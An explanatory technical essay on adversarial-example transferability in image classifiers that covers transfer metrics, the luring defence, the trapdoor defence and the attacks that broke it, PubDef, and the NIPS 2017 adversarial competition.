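Most studies of transfer report the attack success rate on the target, which Wang and colleagues call the transfer attack success rate (TASR). It is the share of all examples made on the surrogate that the target misclassifies. For examples made on T and tested on M, it equals 1 − AC_M, or 0.33 in the 1,000-input example.

This rate usually includes examples that failed on the surrogate, as in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), which measured transfer between 306 ordered pairs of image classifiers. The right denominator depends on the attacker. An attacker who needs any picture that fools M can test each example on T first and send only the 800 that work there, so the relevant rate is 1 − IAR, or 0.40. An attacker who needs to alter one particular picture may find that the attack fails on T, so the lower rate is more realistic for them.

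Examples that fail on the surrogate can still fool the other model. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) made examples on ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255. FGSM fooled ResNet-50 49.2% of the time and another classifier, VGG-16, 54.6% of the time. At least 5.4% of the images therefore fooled VGG-16 but not the surrogate, and a rate like 1 − IAR would leave them out. VGG-16 may have misclassified some of these images even before the attack, since the success rate is calculated over all adversarial examples. With repeated steps, the success rate rose to 99.6% on ResNet-50 and fell to 36.5% on VGG-16, the same trade-off that Dong and colleagues found.

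A low TASR may also just mean that the target is hard to fool. To allow for this, Wang, Zheng and colleagues divide by the white-box attack success rate (WASR), the rate at which the same attack succeeds when they make the examples on the target itself:

nTASR = TASR / WASR of the target

If a direct attack on M succeeded 99% of the time, the example's TASR of 0.33 would give a normalised rate of 0.33. If the direct attack succeeded only 40% of the time, the normalised rate would be 0.83, which would suggest that the transferred attack achieves most of what that method can achieve directly.

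*The Effect of Class Definitions on the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) divides by the success rate on the surrogate instead. This transferability score measures how much of the attack's success carries over to another model. The choice of measure can change a comparison considerably. Wang and colleagues attacked two robustly trained classifiers, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B, with PGD at a budget of 4/255. Direct attacks succeeded 32.2% of the time on ResNet-50 and 14.2% on ConvNeXt-B. The last two columns below follow from their figures.

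| Direction | TASR | Divided by the target's direct rate | Divided by the surrogate's direct rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt-B | 1.4% | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| ConvNeXt-B to ResNet-50 | 6.8% | 0.21 | 0.48 |

Transfer from ConvNeXt-B looks about five times as successful by the raw rate, twice as successful after dividing by the target's rate, and eleven times as successful after dividing by the surrogate's. All three calculations are correct. For a front component, dividing by the target's rate is usually the most useful, because it distinguishes an M that is hard to fool even directly from one that only resists examples made on T. But the result depends on the strength of the direct attack. If P hides its gradient, the direct attack on T is weaker, and transfer from M to T looks better than it is. A normalised rate above 1 is the warning sign of a hidden gradient that Athalye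 and colleagues describe.

### How the protocol changes the result

The 14.3% given earlier as the best average transfer from an ordinary ResNet-50 comes from Wang and colleagues' July 2026 comparison of evaluation protocols. The three targets were ConvNeXt-B and two vision transformers (ViT-B and Swin-B). OPS, which transforms the image in many ways while computing gradients, was the best of the seven attacks in all four settings.

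| Attacker's goal | Budget | Best average transfer | The same attack on the surrogate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Any wrong label | 16/255 | 71.9% | 99.8% |
| Any wrong label | 4/255 | 14.3% | 96.4% |
| A chosen wrong label | 16/255 | 11.7% | 100.0% |
| A chosen wrong label | 4/255 | 0.3% | 95.0% |

OPS still fooled the surrogate at least 95% of the time in every setting, so failed optimisation does not explain the drop. But AWT, another of the seven attacks, got its chosen label on the surrogate only 13.6% of the time at 16/255 and never at 4/255, so its targeted transfer rate of zero is little evidence of whether the models share weaknesses.

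Wang and colleagues see the drop from 71.9% to 14.3% as support for their objection that a budget of 16/255 can degrade the picture itself. That is plausible, but the drop does not measure the damage, because a smaller budget also gives the attacker less room to exploit weaknesses the models share. The size of the perturbation alone can't explain the 71.9%, since plain PGD with the same surrogate and budget transferred only 6.2% of the time. OPS may produce patterns that are more disruptive at the same size, or it may exploit more of the shared weaknesses. Testing random patterns of the same size and coarseness would help separate these two explanations.

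The targeted figures may also be too low. Wang, Zheng and colleagues list ten steps for both targeted and untargeted attacks on classifiers, whereas Wang, Ge and colleagues use 300 for targeted ones. Longer runs helped considerably in the tests by Suya and colleagues, so OPS might exceed 11.7% with more steps. The comparison still shows that a transfer rate means very little unless the budget and the attacker's goal are reported with it.

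### What to report

AC_MoP measures the strength of the attack when the examples come from T, but it measures transfer when they come from M, so the direction of transfer has to be stated first. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, warn against judging a defended model only by examples made on the original one. One model in their tests lost almost no accuracy to transferred examples, although a stronger attack could reduce its accuracy to 0%. They define a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the gap between the model's true risk and the risk that the attack reveals.

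A sound report therefore gives the attack's success on the surrogate, its success when run directly on the target, and enough detail about steps and stopping to judge whether either could have been higher. It also gives the budget, the attacker's goal, the exact set of inputs in the denominator and the treatment of clean errors. For the 1,000-input example, it might read: "We made untargeted PGD examples on T, with a budget of 8/255, from 1,000 images that M and T both classified correctly. They fooled T on 800 images, M on 330, and both on 320. PGD examples made directly on M fooled it on 990. We ran each attack until its success on M levelled off." A reader could calculate TASR, the normalised rate and IAR from this. With the number of shared mistakes, they could also calculate DR and DAC.

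## A front network trained so that attacks do not transfer

Bernhard and colleagues trained a network P to go in front of an already trained classifier M, which they left unchanged, so that attacks on the augmented model T = M∘P would not work on M. Resizing steps and denoisers, by contrast, affect transfer as a side effect of their main purpose. The researchers wanted T to give the same label as M on clean images, which they call prediction neutrality. They also wanted M to give a different label from T, ideally the correct one, on adversarial examples made on T, which they call adversarial luring.

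Each aim is easy to meet alone. If P is the identity, T keeps all of M's predictions, but every attack transfers. A P that scrambles every picture may stop transfer, but it makes T useless. P therefore has to change the image M receives without changing the label M gives it.

### The loss

A classifier computes a score, called a logit, for each class and outputs the class with the highest logit. Let α be the class that M ranks first on a clean image x, and β the class it ranks second. If a small change to x makes M misclassify it, the wrong class is likely to be β. Bernhard and colleagues train P so that T also ranks α first but no longer ranks β second.

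Write hᵢ for T's logit for class i on the image x, and c for T's strongest alternative to α. The loss is

L = −λ(h_α − h_β) + max(0, h_c − h_α)

The first term becomes more negative as the gap between α and β widens, so minimising the loss trains T to assign high confidence to α and low confidence to β. The second term, which promotes prediction neutrality, is zero when T ranks α first and positive when another class ranks higher. The coefficient λ sets the weight given to widening the gap relative to keeping M's label.

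The slides for the conference version, *Luring Transferable Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Neural Networks* (Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre, 2021), define c as the class with T's second-highest logit. This class is the strongest alternative to α whenever T ranks α first. But if T ranks α second, the definition read literally makes c equal to α, so the second term is zero just when T needs correcting. The term works as intended only if c is the highest-scoring class other than α.

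Suppose M's logits on a picture are 5 for cat, 4 for dog and 1 for truck, so α is cat and β is dog. Suppose also that P changes the picture so that T's logits are 4, 1 and 3. T still answers "cat", but its second choice is now truck. With λ = 0.5, the loss is

L = −0.5 × (4 − 1) + max(0, 3 − 4) = −1.5

The table compares this with the identity and with a P that pushes dog down even further.

| What P does | Cat | Dog | Truck | T's label | Loss, λ = 0.5 | Loss, λ = 0.1 |
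|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing (identity) | 5 | 4 | 1 | Cat | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Makes truck the second choice | 4 | 1 | 3 | Cat | −1.5 | −0.3 |
| Pushes dog down further | 4 | −1 | 4.5 | Truck | −2.0 | 0.0 |

With λ = 0.5, the last row has the lowest loss even though T's label is wrong, because the gap of 5 between cat and dog outweighs the penalty of 0.5 for ranking truck first. With λ = 0.1, the middle row has the lowest loss. The two rows tie at λ = 0.25. A defender who wants stronger luring therefore risks losing some of M's predictions on clean inputs.

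This trade-off exists because P can only affect M's logits by producing another image, and changing the image changes several logits at once. A change that makes a cat look less like a dog may make it look more like a truck. If P could set each logit separately, it could satisfy both terms by raising only the logit for cat. The first term also cannot fall forever, because P's output has to be a valid image and M's logits are bounded over valid images.

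The loss doesn't require P(x) to look like x, and it sets no minimum gap between α and c. As long as T ranks cat first, truck can be a close second without a penalty.

### Where the attacker ends up

That narrow gap changes the direction of the attack. In the middle row of the table, T's logit for cat is 1 above truck and 3 above dog, so the easiest way to fool T is probably to make the picture look more like a truck. M's logit for cat is 1 above dog and 4 above truck. If the attacker's change raises the logit for truck by 1.5 in both models, T classifies the picture as a truck, but M still classifies it as a cat.

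A different change can fool both models. If it lowers the cat logit by 1.5 in both, T's logits become 2.5, 1 and 3, and M's become 3.5, 4 and 1. T then predicts "truck" and M predicts "dog". The disagreement rate (DR) counts both this example and the earlier one, while the inefficient adversarial examples rate (IAR) counts only the earlier one, which M classifies correctly.

Real perturbations won't change the two models' logits by equal amounts, and a small change in pixels won't always close a small gap in logits. But the example does explain why the loss targets M's second choice. It also implies that the method needs at least three classes. With only two, c and β are the same class, so there is no other wrong label to lead the attacker towards, and the loss can only widen the gap between the two classes.

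### Training P

Each training step works as follows:

1. Run a batch of clean images through M and record α and β for each image.
2. Run the same images through P and then M to get T's logits, and find c.
3. Compute the loss and its gradient with respect to P's parameters.
4. Update P and leave M's parameters unchanged.

The images need no labels because α and β come from M, so the loss also rewards T for repeating M's errors. If M classifies a deer as a horse, α is "horse", and the second term penalises T for giving the correct answer.

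The luring loss also needs no adversarial examples, only clean images, so any resistance to transfer has to come indirectly from the change in how T ranks the classes. Adversarial training, the usual way to make a classifier robust, takes a lot of computation because it runs an attack on the model at every step and trains on the results.

Although M stays frozen, standard training of P requires M's parameters as well as its outputs, because the gradient has to pass backwards through M to reach P. M's owner has those parameters, so they can add P to a finished classifier and later remove it.

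### Three controls

T might resist transfer simply because it is deeper than M, or because any extra network in front distorts the gradient. Bernhard and colleagues compared the luring method with three other ways of training an augmented model.

| Name | What they trained | Training objective | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack | P and M together | Predict the correct labels | Whether the larger architecture is enough |
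| Auto | P on its own | Reproduce the input image | Whether a nearly neutral P is enough |
| C_E | P, with M frozen | Reproduce M's scores for all classes | Whether training P through M is enough without the luring loss |
| Luring | P, with M frozen | Minimise the luring loss | – |

Stack is the least direct comparison because it adds P and also changes M through retraining. If attacks fail to transfer from Stack to the original M, the cause may be P or the different parameters in the rest of the network. Auto uses the original M, but its P is an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input without regard to how M responds.

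C_E is the closest control because it differs from the luring network mainly in its objective. Both use the same frozen M and need no labels. In the cat example, C_E would be trained to reproduce M's preference for dog over truck, while the luring network would be trained to remove it.

The identity is a perfect solution for both Auto and C_E, because it reproduces the image and M's scores exactly. Training therefore pushes both controls towards making T identical to M, where transfer is complete. The controls are good evidence that adding a network while keeping M's predictions does not by itself stop transfer. But they can't show that lowering the score of the class M ranks second is what reduces it, because the luring network is also the only one of the three trained to depart from the identity.

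Two further controls would help separate these explanations. Setting λ to zero would leave only the second term, so P would have to keep M's label but could rank the other classes in any order. Replacing β with a randomly chosen wrong class would still force a change in T's logits without targeting M's most likely mistake. If a network trained either way resisted transfer as well as the luring network does, the choice of β would not be the reason for that resistance.

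### Clean accuracy and transfer

Bernhard and colleagues ran the comparison on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers with one class for each digit. M is a convolutional classifier in each case, based on the VGG family for SVHN and CIFAR-10. P is a network that takes an image and returns one of the same size.

Prediction neutrality is only approximate. Of the three datasets, clean accuracy dropped most on CIFAR-10, from 89.3% for M to 85.3% for T.

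To measure transfer, they attacked each augmented model with gradient methods, including FGSM, PGD and MIM, at several budgets. They then gave M only the examples that fooled all four augmented models. The luring network had the highest DR and IAR, so M was more likely to disagree with T on examples from the luring network than on those from the other networks, and more likely to classify them correctly.

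Both rates generally fell as the budget grew. A larger budget lets the attacker push an example further past T's decision boundary, and the extra change may also push it past M's. The luring network makes transfer less likely but does not prevent it.

Bernhard and colleagues report DR and IAR as curves, but their defence tests show roughly how large the differences are. On SVHN with a budget of 0.06 (about 15/255), the strongest gradient attacks reduced the accuracy of all four augmented models to almost zero. M still correctly classified 58% of the examples made through the luring network, compared with 10% for C_E, 6% for Stack and 3% for Auto. Because T is almost always wrong, these figures are close to the IAR for those attacks. The gap between the luring network and C_E is too large to be due to the extra layers alone.

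### Perturbation size and the direction of the gradients

Bernhard and colleagues found that the perturbations needed to fool each augmented model were similar in size. This counts against one possible explanation for these results, that the luring network makes T easier to fool, so very small perturbations might be enough for T but too weak for M.

On MNIST, attacks on the luring network had to change more pixels. Bernhard and colleagues treat this as a sign that T relies on different features from M, but it could also happen if P merely spreads out the influence of each pixel. In the earlier two-pixel example, M scores the image as 3x₁ − x₂, and lowering the first pixel by slightly more than 0.6 fools it. If P averages the two pixels, M still uses the same score, but no change to one pixel within the budget of 1 can fool T, so the attacker has to change both.

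Bernhard and colleagues also drew saliency maps, which show the pixels a network is most sensitive to. For an MNIST digit, they show the gradient of the classification loss alongside maps of how P's output responds to each input pixel, for three augmented models. Such maps can show that different versions of P are sensitive to different parts of a picture. But an MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the Jacobian of P has 784 × 784 entries, or more than 600,000. A map with one value per input pixel cannot show where in the output each pixel has its effect, or how M then processes it.

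The test on SVHN and CIFAR-10 is more informative because it directly compares the gradients of M's and T's logits for each class with respect to the input image. If the two gradients have opposite signs at some pixel, brightening that pixel raises the class's logit in one model and lowers it in the other. In every class, opposite signs were more frequent with the luring network than with the controls for over 80% of examples.

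The 80% is a share of examples, not of pixels. A picture counts towards the 80% if signs differ at more of its pixels with the luring network than with a control, for example if they differ at 45% of pixels rather than 40%. Two unrelated gradients would differ in sign at about half the pixels, so a higher rate than the control's does not mean that the gradients of M and T point in opposite directions overall.

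The result still bears on transfer, because an FGSM step on T helps M at pixels where the gradients of the two losses have opposite signs. But counting signs weights all pixels equally. M and T could have the same signs at most pixels and opposite signs at the few that affect M most. Transfer would then be worse than you would expect from the count. The cosine similarity or the sum of sign(g_T) · g_M would take the size of the gradients into account.

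### Does T use different features?

Bernhard and colleagues claim that attacks on T exploit features that M either computes robustly or associates with a different class. They also conclude that the luring loss makes T and M rely on different useful features, but this is less interesting because, taken literally, it is true of almost any front component. When P is not the identity, f and f∘P are usually different functions.

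The measurements don't establish that, because the features could respond in the same way in both models while the gaps between the logits differ. In the cat example, raising the logit for truck by 1.5 in both models fools T but not M, because the gap between cat and truck is larger in M. Different gaps would also explain why DR and IAR fall with larger budgets. They are unlikely to be the whole explanation, however, because the sign comparison indicates that M and T respond differently to the same changes in pixels.

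Another possibility is that T uses the same feature as M but computes it from different pixels, as when P swaps the two pixels in the earlier example. M's only feature there is non-robust, yet M correctly classifies the adversarial example made on T. The swap would also pass two of the tests above, because the gradients have opposite signs at both pixels and fooling either model takes a perturbation of the same size.

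The examples could also exploit blind spots in P that have little to do with useful features, like the adversarial bugs that Crawford and colleagues identified using retrained copies of a network. A similar test would be to train several luring networks for the same M and check whether examples made through one also fool T when another replaces it. If they don't, the attack probably exploits details of one particular P.

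Researchers could test the feature account directly by recording which of M's internal features change when T receives an adversarial example, then giving the same example to M without P and checking whether those features still change. If they don't, researchers could attack those features directly in M, with the same budget, to help determine whether the features are robust or this particular perturbation just failed to reverse them.

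## The luring network as a defence against black-box attacks

Bernhard and colleagues propose two uses for the luring network. In both, the attacker can send T unlimited inputs and see its scores, but cannot see M's scores or either model's parameters. The attacker makes adversarial examples against T and relies on transfer to fool M.

In the first use, a single system runs every input through both M and T. If the two labels agree, the system returns that label, and if they differ, it treats the input as an attack. The attacker therefore needs an input to which both models give the same wrong label. Detection adversarial accuracy (DAC) measures how often the attacker fails to find one. Each input requires one pass through P and two through M.

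In the second use, a company puts T in ordinary devices and keeps M for a critical system that the attacker cannot query. For example, a manufacturer might sell a consumer camera that contains T and use M in a camera that controls entry to a secure building. The attacker can test examples on the consumer camera without limit, then use one at the building. Nobody compares the two models' outputs there, so an attack succeeds if M's label is wrong, even if it differs from T's. The relevant measure is therefore AC_M, M's accuracy on the attacked inputs. The drawback is that the consumer camera is less accurate on clean pictures than it would be with M.

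### Results on house numbers

Bernhard and colleagues tested both uses with two query attacks and a set of gradient attacks. The query attacks, SPSA and ECO, both use T's scores. SPSA estimates a gradient from them. ECO raises or lowers blocks of pixels by the full perturbation budget and searches, without estimating a gradient, for the combination that works best against T. MIM-W stands for the strongest of several gradient attacks tuned for transfer. The gradient attacks use T's true gradient, which the attacker doesn't have in either scenario. Bernhard and colleagues include them as a stricter test and to anticipate better query attacks.

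The table gives the results on SVHN at a budget of 0.08 (about 20/255). Stack, Auto and C_E are the three control networks, trained without the luring loss. Every attack reduced the augmented model T's accuracy to 9% or less.

| Attack on T | Measure | Stack | Auto | C_E | Luring |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SPSA | AC_M | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.94 |
| SPSA | DAC | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.96 |
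| ECO | AC_M | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| ECO | DAC | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.86 |
| MIM-W | AC_M | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| MIM-W | DAC | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.67 |

Luring works very well against the query attacks. M still gets at least 84% of the attacked pictures right, compared with 29% with the best control. The gradient attacks do much more damage, and the gap widens as the perturbation budget ε grows. When ε rises from 0.03 to 0.08, M's accuracy falls from 96% to 94% against SPSA, a query attack, but from 81% to 48% against MIM-W, a gradient attack.

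The MIM-W figures are probably the safer guide, even though MIM-W gives the attacker more access than the scenarios allow. An attacker with unlimited queries could train a copy of T on its outputs and take gradients from the copy. Those gradients would be less accurate than T's own, so the attacker would probably do worse than MIM-W. The SPSA and ECO results don't show how much worse.

An AC_M of 0.48 is also a weak guarantee for a critical system. The attack succeeds on 52% of pictures, and if successes were independent across pictures, an attacker who tried two would get at least one past M about 77% of the time.

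### Smaller gains on harder pictures

The advantage over the controls is much smaller on CIFAR-10. Against the strongest gradient attacks at ε = 0.03 (about 8/255), Bernhard and colleagues report an AC_M of 0.30 with the luring network, 0.24 with Stack and 0.15 with C_E. With 1,000 test images, the six-percentage-point lead over Stack has a margin of error of about four points. The lead is therefore probably real for these particular networks, but another training run might give a noticeably different one.

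Stack is the least direct test of the luring loss, but it is a serious alternative for a defender. Anyone with labelled training data can retrain the whole augmented model in the ordinary way, put it in the ordinary devices, and get most of the protection that luring gives on CIFAR-10. C_E protects M better than Stack does on SVHN but worse on CIFAR-10, so tests on a new dataset need both controls.

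On ImageNet they used only C_E. M was MobileNetV2, a small classifier designed for phones.

| Budget | AC_M, C_E | AC_M, luring | DAC, C_E | DAC, luring |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4/255 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 5/255 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 6/255 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.33 |

The method still works on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and larger images. But M's accuracy falls by more than half when the perturbation limit rises from 4/255 to 6/255, and many transfer studies use 16/255. The ImageNet experiment also has no Stack control, so it doesn't show how much more protection the method gives than ordinary retraining.

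A more basic question about the second use is why the ordinary devices should contain M at all. At 4/255, examples made on the luring network's T fool M 60% of the time. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found a rate of only 14.3% at the same budget for the best attack from an ordinary ResNet-50 to other architectures. The two figures come from different models and attacks, and MobileNetV2 may be easier to fool. Still, a company that wants to keep attackers away from M might do better to ship an unrelated classifier. Luring makes more sense when the company has no labelled data to train a second classifier, since training P requires none.

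Bernhard and colleagues also put a luring network in front of an adversarially trained M. They present luring as compatible with other defences, and the two might combine well because adversarial training limits how far a small change can move M's scores, while luring is meant to point the attacker's change in an unhelpful direction. But they report no Stack or C_E control for this test. An adversarially trained classifier resists many transferred examples even without a luring network. In the tests by Sitawarin and colleagues, the best such classifier on CIFAR-10 kept 68.8% accuracy under the most successful of 264 transfer attacks. A high AC_M in this test could therefore come almost entirely from M, and the missing controls would separate M's contribution from the luring network's.

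### The cost in false alarms

The second use produces no false alarms because it doesn't compare the two models. The first produces one for every clean input on which M and T disagree. On CIFAR-10, these inputs include the 10.2% of clean test images that only one model classifies correctly. Both models are wrong on a further 7.6% and may give different wrong labels, so the false alarm rate is between 10.2% and 17.8%. On ImageNet, the accuracy and agreement figures imply a rate of at least 13.8%.

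For comparison, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) note in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* that many earlier detection defences set their false-positive rate at 5%. Those detectors compute a suspicion score, so their owners can choose the rate by moving a threshold. Two labels either agree or disagree, so comparing them provides no threshold to move. To reduce false alarms, a defender could instead compare the two models' scores and raise an alarm only when they differ strongly, but that would let more attacks through, and the published DAC figures would no longer apply.

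Some false alarms prevent errors, because they occur on pictures that M would have misclassified. If the system refuses to answer when M and T disagree, its accuracy on the CIFAR-10 pictures it does answer is at least 91.5%, slightly better than the 89.3% of M alone. But it also refuses some pictures that M would have classified correctly, and these make up 7.1% of all the pictures.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Suppose an ImageNet system receives 1,000 pictures, of which 10 are adversarial examples with a budget of 4/255. M alone would get about six of them wrong, and comparing M with T lowers that to about 4.5. These figures use the worst AC_M and the worst DAC, which may come from different attacks. However, the system also raises an alarm on about 137 of the 990 clean pictures. That might be tolerable if an alarm only triggers a second photograph, but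 hardly if a person has to look at each one.

Comparing M's prediction with T's adds even less against SPSA and ECO. On SVHN at ε = 0.08, it raises the share of failed attacks by two percentage points, because M already classifies most of those adversarial examples correctly. A defender who expects only query attacks can use M's prediction alone and get nearly all the benefit of luring.

### Trapdoors, a decoy inside the classifier

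Another defence that tries to steer the attacker puts the decoy in the classifier's own parameters. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, train a model to have weaknesses of their choosing, which they call trapdoors, and then watch for inputs that exploit them. They build the defence in three stages:

1. For each label y_t they want to protect, they choose a faint pattern Δ, such as five small squares of random noise. They add it to some of the training pictures and change those pictures' labels to y_t.
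2. They train the classifier F on clean and altered pictures together, minimising ℓ(y, F(x)) + λ · ℓ(y_t, F(x + Δ)). Here ℓ is the classification loss, and λ sets the weight given to learning the trapdoor.
3. They record the average activation of the network's last hidden layer on pictures containing Δ. This is the trapdoor's signature. When a new input produces activations too similar to a signature, measured by the cosine between them, the system rejects it.

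Adding Δ to almost any picture changes its label to y_t, so an attacker who follows the gradient towards y_t tends to find a perturbation that affects the network as Δ does. Shan and colleagues report that their detector caught over 94% of adversarial examples from six attack methods at a false-positive rate of 5%, when the attackers did not know about the trapdoors.

This attacker has more access than the one in the luring study, with all of the classifier's parameters but not its training data or the detector. The luring network could not be tested against such an attacker, because anyone who has the parameters of T also has M.

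Trapdoors and luring also need transfer to fail in opposite directions. Shan and colleagues found that even if an attacker removes the trapdoors, adversarial examples made on the cleaned-up model don't transfer to the one with trapdoors, so the model containing the decoy is protected. Luring exposes the model containing the decoy, and adversarial examples made on it must fail to transfer to the protected model, which has no decoy.

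The later history of trapdoors is a warning for any defence of this kind. In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, Carlini (2020) attacked an early version at a budget of 8/255. His first attempt maximised a weighted combination of two goals, fooling the classifier and staying unlike the signature. It reduced the detector's AUC to 0.46. The AUC is the probability that a detector finds a random adversarial input more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. The defence's designers had tried the same formulation without success, and Carlini could not explain the difference.

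His second attempt reduced the AUC to 0.02, and the detector caught none of the examples at a false-positive rate of 10%. He completed the attack two and a half hours after first reading the code. Keeping the signature secret did not help either, because the attacker could estimate it by averaging the activations of their own adversarial examples.

Shan and colleagues then added randomness and checks on more layers. Bryniarski and colleagues attacked a version that ignores a random selection of neurons when it compares activations. Shan and colleagues had reported that 2% of attacks on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.01 succeeded. The new attack succeeded every time at a false-positive rate of 5%. It also reduced three other detection defences to 0% accuracy while their detectors did worse than guessing. In all four cases the attacker knew everything about the classifier and the detector, which is more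 than Shan and colleagues assumed.

The improvement over earlier attacks lies in how the attacker spends the budget. With a weighted combination, an attack can go on making an input less suspicious long after the detector has accepted it, using up changes it needs to fool the classifier. Bryniarski and colleagues instead work on one goal at a time, switching whenever the current one is met. They also remove from each step the part that would undo progress on the other goal. If g₁ is the gradient for the current goal and g₂ the gradient for the other, the step follows

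g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) · g₂

which is perpendicular to g₂. A small enough step in that direction leaves the other goal almost unaffected.

### An attacker who knows about the luring network

Bernhard and colleagues argue that an attacker gains nothing by knowing that the luring network is there. The knowledge gives the attacker no new access, since they still see only T's scores and M stays hidden. But an attacker who knows what P was trained to do can choose a different attack on T, and the study reports no attack aimed at fooling M and T together.

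One such attack would target the class that the luring loss pushes down. In the earlier example, M's logits were 5 for cat, 4 for dog and 1 for truck, and T's were 4, 1 and 3. An attacker who accepts any wrong label tends to end up at "truck", as the defender intends. An attacker who suspects luring could target "dog" instead, since any public classifier is likely to rank dog second for that picture. If a change raises the dog logit by 3.1 in both models, T's logits become 4, 4.1 and 3, and M's become 5, 7.1 and 1. Both models then wrongly answer "dog", so comparing their answers doesn't detect the attack. The attack might fail within the perturbation budget, because it takes a larger change than reaching "truck" does and real perturbations don't move both models' logits equally. However, it needs only T's scores and would be easy to test.

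The first use also leaks information in another way. If the system refuses to answer whenever M and T disagree, the attacker learns something about M from each refusal. The attacker could exploit this with the Boundary Attack, which needs no scores. They would start from a picture that the system accepts as a truck, move towards a picture of a cat, and treat each refusal as a failed move. Every picture kept in this way would fool both models. Nobody has reported how small the final perturbation would be. The defender could hide the alarm by returning T's label anyway and marking the input for later inspection, but the system would still have given the wrong answer.

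The second use depends on nobody extracting T from a device. An attacker with T's parameters can discard P and attack M directly, without relying on transfer. Bernhard and colleagues acknowledge this, and their slides list an extension to attackers with more knowledge as future work. Requiring T's parameters to stay secret is awkward for a defence that puts T in ordinary devices. Sitawarin and colleagues warn that attackers can reverse-engineer a model deployed to users and recover its weights, and they restrict their own defence to models whose weights stay secret.

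Extraction would defeat the first use as well. The attacker would have the gradients of both models and could apply the method of Bryniarski and colleagues, with one goal of making T give a chosen wrong label and another of making M give the same label. A simple combined attack might struggle where the gradients of M and T conflict, but this method is meant to handle such conflicts by removing the conflicting part of each step.

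Designers of defences often overestimate how well they have covered such possibilities. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes successful attacks on 13 published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks on them.

### Attacks made on unrelated models

An attacker can also ignore T and make adversarial examples on a third classifier. The luring network leaves M's parameters unchanged, so these examples affect M exactly as they would without P. In the second use, luring therefore gives no protection against them. In the first, the comparison with T may still catch some, because an example escapes detection only if T gives the same wrong label after P has changed the picture. Bernhard and colleagues report no tests with surrogates unrelated to T, so nobody knows how many it would catch.

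The omission matters because public classifiers can be very effective surrogates. Sitawarin and colleagues tested 264 pairings of a public model with an attack algorithm, and the best pairing left undefended classifiers with no correct answers. An attacker has to know which pairing to use, but they note that a few queries to the target can help the attacker choose a good surrogate. In the second use of luring, the attacker can query T without limit. Since T contains M, an example from a public model that fools T might be more likely than average to fool M, though the luring network is designed to weaken that connection.

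Unlike luring, their own defence, PubDef, changes the target's parameters. They train the target on adversarial examples made on a few public models. For CIFAR-10 they choose four: an ordinary classifier, two adversarially trained ones (each for a different way of measuring the budget), and one trained to cope with corrupted images, such as noisy or blurred ones. The examples don't depend on the target, so they are made once, before training starts. At each training step they pick one of the public models at random and train the target on that model's examples together with clean pictures.

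The CIFAR-10 target was trained on only four of the 264 attacks, but its accuracy was nearly as high under the worst of all 264 (88.6%) as under the worst of those four (90.3%).

| Dataset | Undefended: clean | Undefended: worst attack | PubDef: clean | PubDef: worst attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 0.0% | 96.1% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5% | 0.0% | 76.2% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet | 80.4% | 0.0% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

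PubDef is weak in the settings where luring is meant to be strong. PGD with access to its parameters reduces its accuracy to 0%, and Square, a score-based query attack, reduces it to 8.8% on CIFAR-10 after 1,000 queries. Sitawarin and colleagues counter query attacks with a separate defence that adds random noise to each input. This raises accuracy after 1,000 queries to 79.8% but lowers accuracy on clean pictures to 88.9%. They acknowledge that an attacker who can afford to assemble a training set and train a private surrogate might also get past PubDef.

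A company could in principle train M with PubDef and then put a luring network in front of it. The luring network would defend against attackers who query T, and PubDef against those who use public models. Luring works only if M has a weakness on clean pictures that P can disguise, and nobody has tested whether a classifier trained with PubDef still has enough of one.

There appears to be no independent replication of the luring results and no published attack designed specifically against the method. The absence of a successful attack is weak evidence of security, since the trapdoor defence also looked sound until someone broke it in an afternoon. A simple outside test would try examples crafted on a few public classifiers against M alone and against M and T together. This would show what the defence adds when the attacker doesn't craft examples on M and T together.

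## Denoisers and random resizing, used by defenders and by attackers

Bernhard and colleagues built the luring network so that attacks on T would fail against M. Most defenders want transfer to fail in the other direction. They expect attackers to make examples on a bare classifier, so they put P in front of it to make those examples fail.

An early large test of this idea was a contest that Google Brain organised for NIPS 2017, a machine learning conference. Under the rules described in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), teams submitted programs that either attacked images or classified them. The organisers ran every attack on 5,000 secret images and passed the results to every defence, whose score was the share it classified correctly. The attackers could not query the defences. They had a budget between 4/255 and 16/255, and about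 five seconds of computing time per image. The winning attackers ran MIM on several public classifiers at once, choosing those that defenders seemed most likely to use (Sharma, Le and Alzantot, *CAAD 2018*, 2018). The top two of the 107 defence teams both put a component in front of existing classifiers.

### The guided denoiser

Adversarial perturbations often look like fine-grained noise, so the obvious defence is to remove it. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) first trained a denoising network D in the usual way, to turn an attacked image x* back into the clean image x by minimising the pixel difference ‖D(x*) − x‖₁. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, D reduced this difference from 0.044 to 0.016. But Inception v3, the classifier behind it, got only 13.8% of the images right, compared with 14.4%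 without the denoiser. Although the remaining noise was small in the pixels, it grew from layer to layer inside the classifier.

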